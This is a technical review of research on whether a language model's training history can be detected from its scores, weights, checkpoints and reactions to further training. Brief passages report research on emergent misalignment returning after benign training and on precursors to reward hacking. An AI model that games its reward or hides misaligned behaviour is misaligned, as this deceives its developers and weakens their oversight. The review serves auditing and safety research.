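Irrelevant noise can also make CKA too low, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically for two otherwise identical representations. CKA can be too high when a layer has many neurons compared with the number of test inputs, but this is probably a minor problem for Mutlu's layers, which had 64 and 128 neurons for 2,000 images.

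*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) studies how function relates to representation in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. These networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. But networks that keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. If this holds for ordinary networks, a training method that favours robust solutions would leave fewer internal traces of how the model was trained.

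### Two networks that draw the same skull

Mutlu matched networks only on accuracy, so their individual answers could still differ. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose entire behaviour can be seen in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture.

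Kumar and colleagues took their examples from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations by altering the networks that generated them. One of the pictures that evolved this way was a skull. They rearranged its network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

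Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so the internal differences are easy to see. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons represent features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden layers show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing its weights distorts the whole image.

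To describe what happened, Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training towards a fixed objective tends to split one concept into several disconnected pieces (fracture) and to mix features that should be independent (entanglement). They call the opposite a unified factored representation. The contrast remained when they tried other combinations of neurons and random directions of weight change. These checks matter because the choice to display individual neurons is somewhat arbitrary, and the trained network might have looked just as orderly when displayed in other units.

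They attribute much of the contrast to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors first became symmetrical, then came to look something like a face, and only later became a skull. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. But the two processes also differed in their algorithm and in whether people guided the search, so this comparison, unlike Mutlu's, doesn't isolate the effect of order.

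A network's wiring may also affect how organised its features are. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse connections, randomised their weights, and trained the network by gradient descent. With suitable settings, this produced partly organised features, including symmetrical ones. Removing redundant neurons from a trained network gave a similar improvement, but networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on the paper's measure of organisation. Finding that a network is orderly is therefore only weak evidence that it was evolved.

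The evidence from language models is much more limited. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4 might have developed a single way of adding or just learned to handle more cases separately, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

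### Does the internal difference affect later learning?

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether these hidden differences matter in practice. They took evolved and gradient-trained networks that drew the same picture of a skull and fine-tuned each on only part of it. In one experiment, they trained each network step by step to open the skull's mouth and close it again, for 30 cycles, and measured the damage to the rest of the face.

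The evolved networks forgot less on all four tasks that varied the picture in a natural way. When the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, every type of network forgot heavily. The advantage therefore depends on whether the new training fits the regularities the network already represents.

Lehman and Stanley had produced the natural variations by adjusting weights in the evolved networks, so the test may have favored those networks. They therefore had an image-editing model create two new targets, a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The evolved network still forgot less over 120 cycles, though its advantage in pixel error took 26 to 67 cycles to appear. Other generated targets worked less well.

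Lehman and Stanley also found that networks trained by gradient descent forgot more even when they had the evolved network's connections. When they trained ordinary networks to imitate the evolved networks' representations as well as their pictures, forgetting fell significantly on three of the four natural tasks. This makes it more likely that the representation itself was responsible. These networks are tiny and each draws only one picture, so the results don't establish whether matched language models also respond differently to further training.

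### Evidence that networks converge

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), however, reviews a large body of research finding that networks develop similar representations even when their initial weights, sizes, architectures, training objectives and datasets differ. The similarity tends to increase as models become larger and more capable. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, the hypothesis explains this similarity as convergence towards a shared statistical model of the world. If convergence were complete, looking inside a capable model would reveal nothing about how it was trained.

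Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match scores higher by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' rows no longer corresponded, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. They then counted only similarity above the level that shuffling usually produced. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size.

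A different measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of an input's ten closest neighbours in one model are also among its ten closest in the other. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly match in which inputs they represent as similar, but not in how far apart they place them.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also finds real but partial agreement among 162 trained vision models. Their average score for shared features was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a representation built from raw pixels. Untrained networks also resembled one another somewhat, but their shared features differed greatly from those of trained models, so training must produce much of the agreement.

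These results are compatible with Mutlu's. A history score of 0.139 corresponds to an average CKA of 0.861, which convergence researchers could fairly call high. They test whether two networks are more alike than unrelated ones, while Mutlu tested whether they differ at all. An auditor has to work with the remaining differences, which include random scatter as well as traces of the training history.

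*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect smaller differences between networks on harder tasks. It considers two networks whose representations are linearly related to each other in two adjacent layers. Suppose the first of these layers has d neurons, and the task can't be solved to a given accuracy unless at least m of them do useful nonlinear work. Then at least a fraction m/d of the neurons in one network's layer must each match a neuron in the other's. The paper also proves that, for networks with no spare neurons, a linear match at the last layer extends back through the earlier ones.

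If a task needs 120 of a layer's 128 neurons, the theorem guarantees that about 94% will correspond. If it needs only 16, the guarantee falls to 12.5%, and the other 112 neurons can vary with the training history. Mutlu's network had about 420,000 weights for distinguishing ten digits, which probably left plenty of room for variation. Repeating the experiment with harder tasks and smaller networks would show whether the history score falls as the theory predicts.

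## Do models with matching scores react the same way to further training?

Lehman and Stanley's evolved network and gradient-trained network drew the same skull, but fine-tuning damaged one drawing more than the other. An auditor can test two language models with matching scores in a similar way, by giving both the same additional training and evaluating them at intervals to see whether their scores diverge.

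Suppose two endpoints e and e′ get the same scores on a panel, and T is a fixed procedure for further training. If T involved no randomness, it would turn identical weights into identical models, so different scores for T(e) and T(e′) would mean that the weights of e and e′ differed in some way that didn't affect their panel scores. Real training does involve randomness, such as the order of the data, so an auditor has to run T on each endpoint with several seeds and check that scores differ more between the two endpoints than between runs from the same endpoint.

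Further training can expose differences that another benchmark would miss, because each update depends on the weights and on the probabilities a model assigns to text it would rarely write itself. Lu and colleagues' copies of OLMo 2, for example, had similar refusal rates until they all went through the same additional round of training. This test requires more access than running a benchmark, since the auditor needs the weights or at least a service that will fine-tune the model.

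### The same reinforcement learning after SFT or OPD

Acikgoz and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model. They trained one copy by SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and another by OPD with the larger model as the teacher. They used the same mathematics questions in the same order for both. They then took several checkpoints from each copy and gave every checkpoint the same RLVR, with 260 updates and eight answers to each of 64 questions per update. They scored the models by average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

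The two groups began RLVR at overlapping accuracies, with the SFT group slightly ahead on average. After 260 updates, the SFT checkpoints reached 33.4–36.8% and the OPD checkpoints reached 38.5–43.1%. The SFT group had stopped improving by about update 100, while the OPD group was still improving at the end.

Differences in starting entropy don't seem to explain why the SFT models stopped improving. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The starting entropies of the SFT and OPD groups overlapped, and some SFT checkpoints started with higher entropy than OPD checkpoints but finished with lower scores. Low entropy could still limit improvement in general, because a model with zero entropy always writes the same answer and reinforcement learning then has no alternatives to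 compare.

Average entropy doesn't distinguish variety in wording from variety in correctness, but RLVR depends on variety in correctness. The RLVR algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to a question from each answer's reward. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Two hypothetical models could both score 50% even if model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 50% chance on every question. If each question gets eight answers, a group is useful for training when it contains both right and wrong answers. Model A never produces such a group, while model B does 1 − 2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.2% of the time. Model A could still have the same average entropy as model B if the wording of its answers varied enough.

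The experiment doesn't show that the SFT checkpoints resembled model A. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that OPD has an advantage because it trains the student on its own writing, as RLVR does, but they don't establish the mechanism.

The two preparations also differed in other ways. SFT used one stored solution per question, while OPD used four fresh responses. SFT held back 256 questions for validation and cut its examples off at 6,145 tokens, whereas OPD let the student write up to 8,192. The experiment therefore compares two practical recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of whose text the student learned from.

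The ranges cover checkpoints from different points in the preparation, not repeated runs with different seeds, so we don't know how much of the gap could be due to chance. The result also depended on when OPD stopped. The checkpoint from step 50 reached 43.1%, while later checkpoints, whose accuracy had already begun to fall, reached 38.5–40.8%.

OPD also led to better final results in two smaller models, by narrower margins: 26.7–27.5% against 23.1–25.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, and 20.1–21.5% against 18.7–19.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But in these models the OPD checkpoints already scored higher before RLVR, so these results are weaker evidence about models with matching scores.

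A model with a higher score can respond worse to further training. Acikgoz and colleagues used RLVR to raise one copy of the 4B model to 38.5% accuracy, then trained it by OPD, and its accuracy fell to 28.4%. Another copy, first trained with 150 steps of SFT, rose from 33.4% to 35.3% under OPD. The teacher scored about 42%, so imitating a weaker teacher doesn't explain the first copy's drop.

### Which scores predict the outcome?

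In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model's accuracy after SFT predicts its accuracy after RLVR. They trained hundreds of models with different amounts and kinds of SFT data and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after RLVR. A straight-line prediction based on the SFT score therefore has a typical error only about a quarter smaller than a prediction that ignores the score (√(1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.75).

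Repeating the same examples was one cause of misleading scores. Accuracy after SFT often kept rising with more passes through the training data, but the model then gained less from RLVR. Training only on short solutions had a similar effect.

Two other measurements of the same SFT checkpoints predicted the outcome much better. One was the loss on held-out solutions, which rose when a model was trained on the same data too many times, even while its accuracy improved. The other was Pass@64, the proportion of questions a model gets right at least once in 64 attempts. In the invented example, model A would have a Pass@64 of 50% and model B almost 100%.

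When Kang and colleagues varied the number of examples and repetitions for Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation with the final results was 0.75 for ordinary accuracy, 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for Pass@64. An auditor who adds suitable measurements to the panel can therefore detect some of these hidden differences without further training.

Pass@64 may not work as well when the training method varies. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models before and after identical reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. Most of the models differed in how SFT weighted the tokens in its examples. The rankings changed substantially, and among the Qwen3-1.7B checkpoints, the one with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score afterwards. Ranking the models by success over many attempts didn't always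 predict their later order either.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the SFT examples and the text a model writes during reinforcement learning. If an example continues in a way the model almost never would, learning the tokens that lead up to that continuation prepares the model for situations it will rarely meet.

To correct for this, they gave a token less weight during SFT when the model was unlikely to write the rest of the example. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the logic puzzles was 38.3% with this weighting and 13.1% without it, using the same SFT data. That supports their explanation and fits the advantage of OPD, which uses the student's own text. It also means models trained without OPD can respond strongly to RLVR.

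### What remains after fine-tuning is reversed

Further training can also reveal traces of an earlier stage whose visible effect has disappeared. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models in three stages. In the main safety experiment, they trained first on safe responses to harmful requests, then on unsafe responses until the proportion of safe answers returned to its original level, and finally on safe responses again.

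Similar experiments on film reviews made a model's writing more positive or more negative and then reversed the change. A fourth experiment began by creating emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave much more broadly.

To match the models, the researchers first evaluated checkpoints from the second stage every 128 steps, then checked every step near the point where the score crossed its original level. They allowed a difference of less than 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment, and 3 points for misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts. A safety rate estimated from 1,000 prompts can have a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the true safety rates may differ by more than the 0.5-point limit.

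In all four experiments, models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned what they had learned there faster in the third. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with three seeds. Their result is particularly worrying for emergent misalignment, because a few steps of harmful training could bring back the bad behaviour after benign training had suppressed it.

They also looked for a trace without retraining the models. At the end of the second stage, when the scores matched, they measured the average log-probability per token that each model assigned to the first-stage data. These are the results for one seed of the safety experiment with Gemma 2 2B, with the equivalent typical probability of a token:

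| Steps in the first stage | Average log-probability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.376 | 25.3% |
| 128 | −1.152 | 31.6% |
| 256 | −1.103 | 33.2% |
| 512 | −1.064 | 34.5% |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | 35.3% |

The model in the first row had gone through neither of the first two stages, so part of the jump to the second row might come from the second stage, which also trained on answers to harmful requests. The steady increase from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence that the first stage left a trace, and it appeared with all three seeds.

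The film-review experiments showed the same pattern with smaller differences, from about 5.0% to 5.6% for positive reviews. In the misalignment experiment, the probability was always higher than the original model's but didn't rise steadily with the length of the first stage.

The proposed mechanism is that reversing the score restores the total probability of safe answers without restoring the probability of each one. Suppose a model can respond to a request in only four ways, and the first stage trains it on brief refusals. The probabilities might change like this:

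| Response | Original model | After the first stage | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal (safe) | 10% | 72% | 40% |
| Explanation of the danger (safe) | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| Detailed harmful answer | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| Vague harmful answer | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The original and reversed models both answer safely 50% of the time. But the reversed model is four times as likely to give a brief refusal, so it assigns a higher probability to the data from the first stage.

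The reversed model also relearns faster. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. One step of SFT on the brief refusal, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the original model's rate of safe answers from 50% to about 50.5%. The same step raises the reversed model's rate to about 52%. The reversed model gains more because the brief refusal already makes up most of its safe answers.

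In the general theory, the effect of an example also depends on how much the probabilities of other examples change when the model learns it. Huang and colleagues assume that these relationships stay fairly stable during fine-tuning, and they limit the theory to SFT on modest amounts of data. They can't measure the proposed forces directly in a large model, so their experiments test only whether the model's behaviour fits the theory.

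They advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, but the likelihood test requires token probabilities, a suitable reference model, and either the old training data or text very much like it. The test is therefore better suited to checking a specific suspicion, for example that a developer once trained a model on a known set of harmful answers, than to discovering an unknown stage of training.

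### Refusal training that spills over

Differences in pretraining can affect how selectively later training changes a model. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied this in transformers with only two layers. Each input contained four short strings with answers and a fifth without one. The answers showed whether to copy the first or the last symbol of a string, and the model had to apply the same rule to the fifth.

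One group of models was trained on both rules equally throughout pretraining. The other started with 90% of its examples using the last symbol and gradually moved to an equal mix. Bruijns and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 90% on both rules. All 100 runs in the uneven group met this threshold, but only 22 of 100 in the balanced group did. They then trained the remaining models to refuse one task, while 10% of the examples showed normal answers to the other.

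The balanced models also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning. The uneven group did this much less. The same thing happened whichever task the models learned to refuse.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average value. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the uneven group, it fell to 2.1% on the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on the last. The balanced models relied on this layer for both tasks, so a change that made them refuse one could easily affect the other.

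The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about training order. The 22 successful balanced models may not be typical of their group. A gradual change from 90:10 to 50:50 also averages 70:30, so the groups differed in how much they trained on each rule as well as in the order.

A second experiment gave two groups of models nearly the same overall mix of pretraining data. The models learned to write short descriptions of people according to rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. For one group, 40% of the sentences broke the rules throughout pretraining. For the other, this proportion rose from 5% to 80%. All the models then had further training on sentences that followed the rules.

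Both groups now almost never broke the rules when they wrote sentences freely. But when Bruijns and colleagues gave them the beginning of a sentence that triggered a specific rule, the group with the constant mix assigned a higher probability to endings that broke it than the other group did. An auditor who judged the reaction only by freely written text would have missed this difference.

### Further training can also bring models together

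Sometimes the same training removes an initial difference between models. Kang and colleagues gave versions of Qwen3-4B different amounts of SFT, and their accuracy varied widely after SFT but was similar after RLVR. Similar reactions or final scores therefore don't show that two models have the same training history.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) use this effect to make benchmarks fairer. They fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the models' rankings across benchmarks.

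They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which equals 2p − 1 when two benchmarks put a proportion p of all pairs of models in the same order and there are no ties. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks ordered roughly 88% of model pairs the same way on average, up from 76%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a question-answering test, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

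These results suggest that an ordinary benchmark score reflects both how well a model can learn a task and how much its earlier training prepared it for that task. Suppose two models both score 60%, but only one has practised thousands of similar questions. Once the other has practised them too, it may score higher.

The size of the improvement doesn't by itself show which model had practised before, because a model might also improve little if it learns slowly or if the remaining questions are too hard for it. Train-before-test makes the models' preparation more equal but doesn't measure how much each had at the start. It also tries three learning rates for each model and keeps the best result, which makes sense for comparing potential but means that the models don't all receive exactly the same training.

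### When the route affects the scores directly

The panel can detect some path dependence without further training. DPO has a setting called β, which controls the balance between learning from preferred answers and staying close to the starting model. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained copies of Mistral 7B by two routes. One used β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200.

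Pollanen tested the models' logic by measuring the margin between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, adjusted for length. A positive margin means the model favoured the right answer. The average margin over five seeds was +0.29 for the first route and −0.12 for the second. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a physics term for when a system's state depends on its past conditions as well as its current ones.

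However, the second route also had twice as many training steps. A group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would show whether the earlier setting or the longer training caused the decline. The evidence is also limited because the logic test had only three questions and the comparison had only five pairs. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, while a rank-based test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs.

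Even if the training route has a real effect, an auditor can't identify the route from the score. In separate runs that each used one value of β for 200 steps, Pollanen found margins of −0.23 at β = 0.006 and −0.06 at β = 0.009. An auditor who saw a margin of −0.12 couldn't tell whether the developer had changed β during training or used one slightly lower value throughout.

### From a reaction to a history

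If two models with matching scores react differently to further training, they weren't the same beforehand, but here too several histories could explain the difference. A model that improves a lot under RLVR may have gone through OPD, or through SFT with a different weighting of tokens. A model that quickly learns to refuse harmful requests may have had safety training that someone later reversed, or its pretraining data may have contained many refusals. Some behaviours appear only after two stages are combined, so neither stage alone explains them.

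A model's reaction to further training is also a sign of how it works internally, which doesn't always reveal how it was trained. In a few of the settings Bruijns and colleagues tried, balanced pretraining produced separate circuits for the two tasks, and models with separate circuits tended to refuse mistakenly less often, whatever their pretraining. In a more extreme case, Kim's rescaled copy of GPT-2 responded differently to fine-tuning than the unedited copy did, although both came from the same pretraining run.

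An auditor can interpret a model's reaction to further training, like an ordinary score, only by comparing it with the results of models whose histories are known. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiment, a threshold of 37.5% final accuracy would separate every OPD checkpoint from every SFT checkpoint at the 4B scale. But every Qwen3-1.7B checkpoint finished below 28%, so the same threshold would classify all the 1.7B OPD models as SFT. The comparison models have to start from the same pretrained model as the audited model and receive the same further training, with enough different seeds and recipes to show how much the results of each history vary.

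An outsider can build such a set for an open model family that includes the pretrained checkpoint, but usually not for a closed one. Someone who has the final weights but not the rest of the training state can start a new phase of training, but can't exactly continue the developer's original run.

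## What do measurements between checkpoints add?

A developer who saved checkpoints can show how a model reached its final scores. Suppose run A scores 40, 60 and 80 at three checkpoints, while run B scores 40, 90 and 80. The first and last scores can't distinguish the runs, but run A's score moved 20 + 20 = 40 points in total, while run B's moved 50 + 10 = 60. Dividing the net change by the total movement gives 1.0 for run A and about 0.67 for run B.

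A trajectory descriptor is any number computed from two or more checkpoints of one run, such as this ratio. It can rule out some histories that are consistent with the endpoint, but others will remain possible. A run that scored 40, 30 and 80 would have the same total movement (60) and ratio (0.67) as run B, even though it got worse before it improved and run B improved before it got worse.

### The main descriptors

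The same calculations work on weights. Let θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T be the model's weights at successive checkpoints, and let Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ be the change from one checkpoint to the next. As before, ‖·‖ measures overall size.

| Descriptor | Formula |
|---|---|
| Step size | ‖Δₜ‖ |
| Path length, L | the sum of all the step sizes |
| Net displacement, D | ‖θ_T − θ₀‖ |
| Straightness | D / L |
| Turning angle | arccos[(Δₜ · Δₜ₊₁) / (‖Δₜ‖ × ‖Δₜ₊₁‖)] |

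If a model with two weights moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), its step sizes are 3 and 4 and its path length is 7. Its net displacement is 5, so its straightness (net displacement divided by path length) is about 0.71. The path turns by 90° at the middle checkpoint.

Weights can move a long way without changing what a model does, so researchers also measure how far its predictions move. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one checkpoint gives outcome x the probability P(x) and the next gives it Q(x), then

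KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose a checkpoint gives two possible next words 50% each and the next checkpoint gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.74 bits, or 0.53 bits if we swap the checkpoints, so an auditor has to say which direction they measured.

Comparing a model's benchmark answers at two checkpoints shows how many questions it newly gets right and how many it newly gets wrong. The change in score reflects only the difference between these counts, so it can hide many changes in individual answers. For example, *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenR1-7B with the model it was fine-tuned from. After fine-tuning, the score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose 14.1 points, from 42.5% to 56.6%. The model newly got 23.3% of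 the questions right and 9.2% wrong.

### A map of pretraining

In *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) mapped the pretraining of five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. They recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to each of 10,000 texts. They then subtracted averages, so that the squared distance between two checkpoints' lists of values approximates the KL divergence between the checkpoints. This method also works for models of different sizes, whose weights can't be compared directly.

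These are some of the divergences for the 410-million-weight model, in bits per byte of text:

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 0.069 |
| Steps 50,000 and 51,000 | 0.053 |
| Steps 100,000 and 101,000 | 0.023 |
| Two runs with different seeds (average) | 0.11 |
| The 410-million and 1-billion-weight models | 0.28 |
| The 410-million and 6.9-billion-weight models | 1.7 |

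By this measure, 1,000 steps late in training changed the predictions about a fifth as much as changing the seed did. An auditor comparing two runs therefore needs to know which step each checkpoint comes from.

Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the weights had travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, but the predictions spread out much more slowly. Someone would conclude from the weights alone that the model was still changing substantially, but might conclude from the predictions alone that it had nearly settled.

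Kishino and colleagues also found that the trajectories look like spirals in a three-dimensional t-SNE plot, with one turn every 12,000 to 30,000 steps depending on the model. They don't know why. Because t-SNE can distort distances, I would rely more on the divergences than on the spirals.

### Answers that a model finds and then loses

Li and colleagues looked for questions that a model solved at some point during post-training but got wrong at the end. They trained each of three Qwen2.5 models once with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and evaluated eight checkpoints from the GRPO runs. They always took the model's most likely next token, so random sampling couldn't change the answers.

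They first calculated the share of questions that at least one checkpoint got right, then subtracted the final score. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO:

| Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Solved, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% | 15.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |

Averaged over these three benchmarks, the six training runs lost between 20.5% and 32.3% of the questions. These are shares of all questions, although the paper's abstract describes the result as more than 20% of final errors. The shares of final errors are higher. On MATH-500, for example, the model got 26.2% of the questions wrong at the end and had solved about 60% of those at an earlier checkpoint.

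Guessing probably accounts for much of the GPQA-Diamond figure, because each question is multiple choice with four options. A model that guessed independently at eight checkpoints would get about 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the end, so it would seem to have forgotten 65%. But Li and colleagues found the same effect on TheoremQA, where models have to write their own answers. Two models trained with GRPO got 21.9% and 20.4% of the TheoremQA questions right at an earlier checkpoint but wrong at the end.

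Some of the remaining losses could come from questions on which the model was nearly undecided, where a tiny change in the weights can switch the answer, but a further experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question on AIME 2024, either all from the final Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint or spread evenly over eight checkpoints. Using eight checkpoints raised the proportion of questions with at least one right answer by more than 19 percentage points. Some earlier checkpoints could therefore solve problems that the final model rarely solved.

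For an auditor who wants to know whether training ever gave a model a certain ability, a wrong answer from the final checkpoint is weak evidence that it didn't.

### Changes that the main score misses

During training, a model's accuracy can improve while the way it reaches its answers gets worse. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal activations instead of written words in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. They edited problems so that both the right answer and the reasoning needed to reach it changed, then checked whether the models' answers changed to match. Accuracy could rise during training while the models responded less to these edits.

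The pattern depended on the type of model and the task. When the same mathematics problems were presented as two-choice and open-ended questions, the models' sensitivity to edits to their internal reasoning moved in opposite directions during training. Jin and colleagues used these trajectories to change the training procedure, which made the models respond better to the edits. An auditor could run the same edits on the final model, but would need earlier checkpoints to find out when the problem began.

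Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, describe a change that can leave much less trace at the end of training. They followed 4,084 small networks and measured the stable rank of each layer's activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. In 187 runs, the lowest stable rank in any layer fell to 1.5 or less and later recovered, so the final value can't show that it had fallen.

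About 83% of the networks that recovered went on to fit their training data very closely, compared with 27% of the others. But the definition of recovery includes the last measurement, so this doesn't show that the dip predicted success. In experiments with more realistic networks on image data, the relationship depended on the network and its settings.

### Early warnings

Developers would like to use such measurements to detect a failing run before its scores fall. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tested this on recursive training, in which each generation of a model learns from text the previous generation wrote. Zhang tracked the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts and the model's perplexity on real text.

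In five runs of a small model trained on children's stories, entropy fell below half its original value at a median of generation 4. At a median of generation 6, perplexity rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there. The fall in entropy came first in all five runs.

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
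| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 |

Generations 1 and 3 have nearly the same perplexity, but entropy is much lower in generation 3. An auditor who measured only perplexity would see the two checkpoints as matching, while one who also measured entropy could separate them without a trajectory. The earlier checkpoints provide a baseline, since an entropy of 2.12 isn't obviously low until one knows that it started at 3.48.

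The length of the warning depends heavily on how we define collapse. By Zhang's criteria, GPT-2 would get a warning at generation 4 and collapse at generation 7. But its perplexity had already more than doubled from its lowest point by generation 4, so if we count a doubling as collapse, there is no advance warning.

The entropy threshold can also give false alarms. In another GPT-2 run, Zhang mixed in 10% real text. Entropy fell to 1.69 by generation 2, less than half its original value, yet perplexity never rose above 34.0 and had fallen to 29.7 by generation 10.

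Zhang used the entropy signal to control how much synthetic text each generation learned from, and this prevented collapse in the small model. A constant 27% of synthetic text worked slightly better, with a final perplexity of 10.9 compared with 11.9 for the adaptive method. Zhang chose that percentage to match the adaptive method's average, so a developer wouldn't have known it in advance. Still, the result means that preventing collapse didn't require monitoring.

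Two other works report warning signs during reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), in one group of runs an AI agent started taking an unusual number of turns per task about fifteen steps before its reward collapsed. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when the number of turns exceeds about 1.5 times its normal level, but calls this a rule of thumb. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing what its developers intended. It reports a measurable precursor that appears before the model openly hacks its reward and that correlates, across checkpoints, with misbehaviour on other kinds of tasks.

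These measurements are useful to a developer who can still stop a run. An auditor who arrives afterwards has to work out which part of the training recipe caused a change, and a warning sign in the record shows only that something changed.

### When different runs follow the same path

Descriptors can't separate two histories if both produce the same trajectory. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much trajectories vary by chance. It added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed the initial weights and how the text was divided into batches. The new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the original runs, brought the total to ten runs of each size.

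The runs developed in very similar ways. Benchmark accuracy began to improve after about step 1,000 for every seed, and measures of how the models represented grammar and meaning followed similar curves. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise found very similar internal development in four small language models with different seeds, though some details differed.

The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally likely options, a κ of 0.5 would mean two models gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. So a descriptor built from average accuracy might be almost identical in two runs whose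 individual answers often differed.

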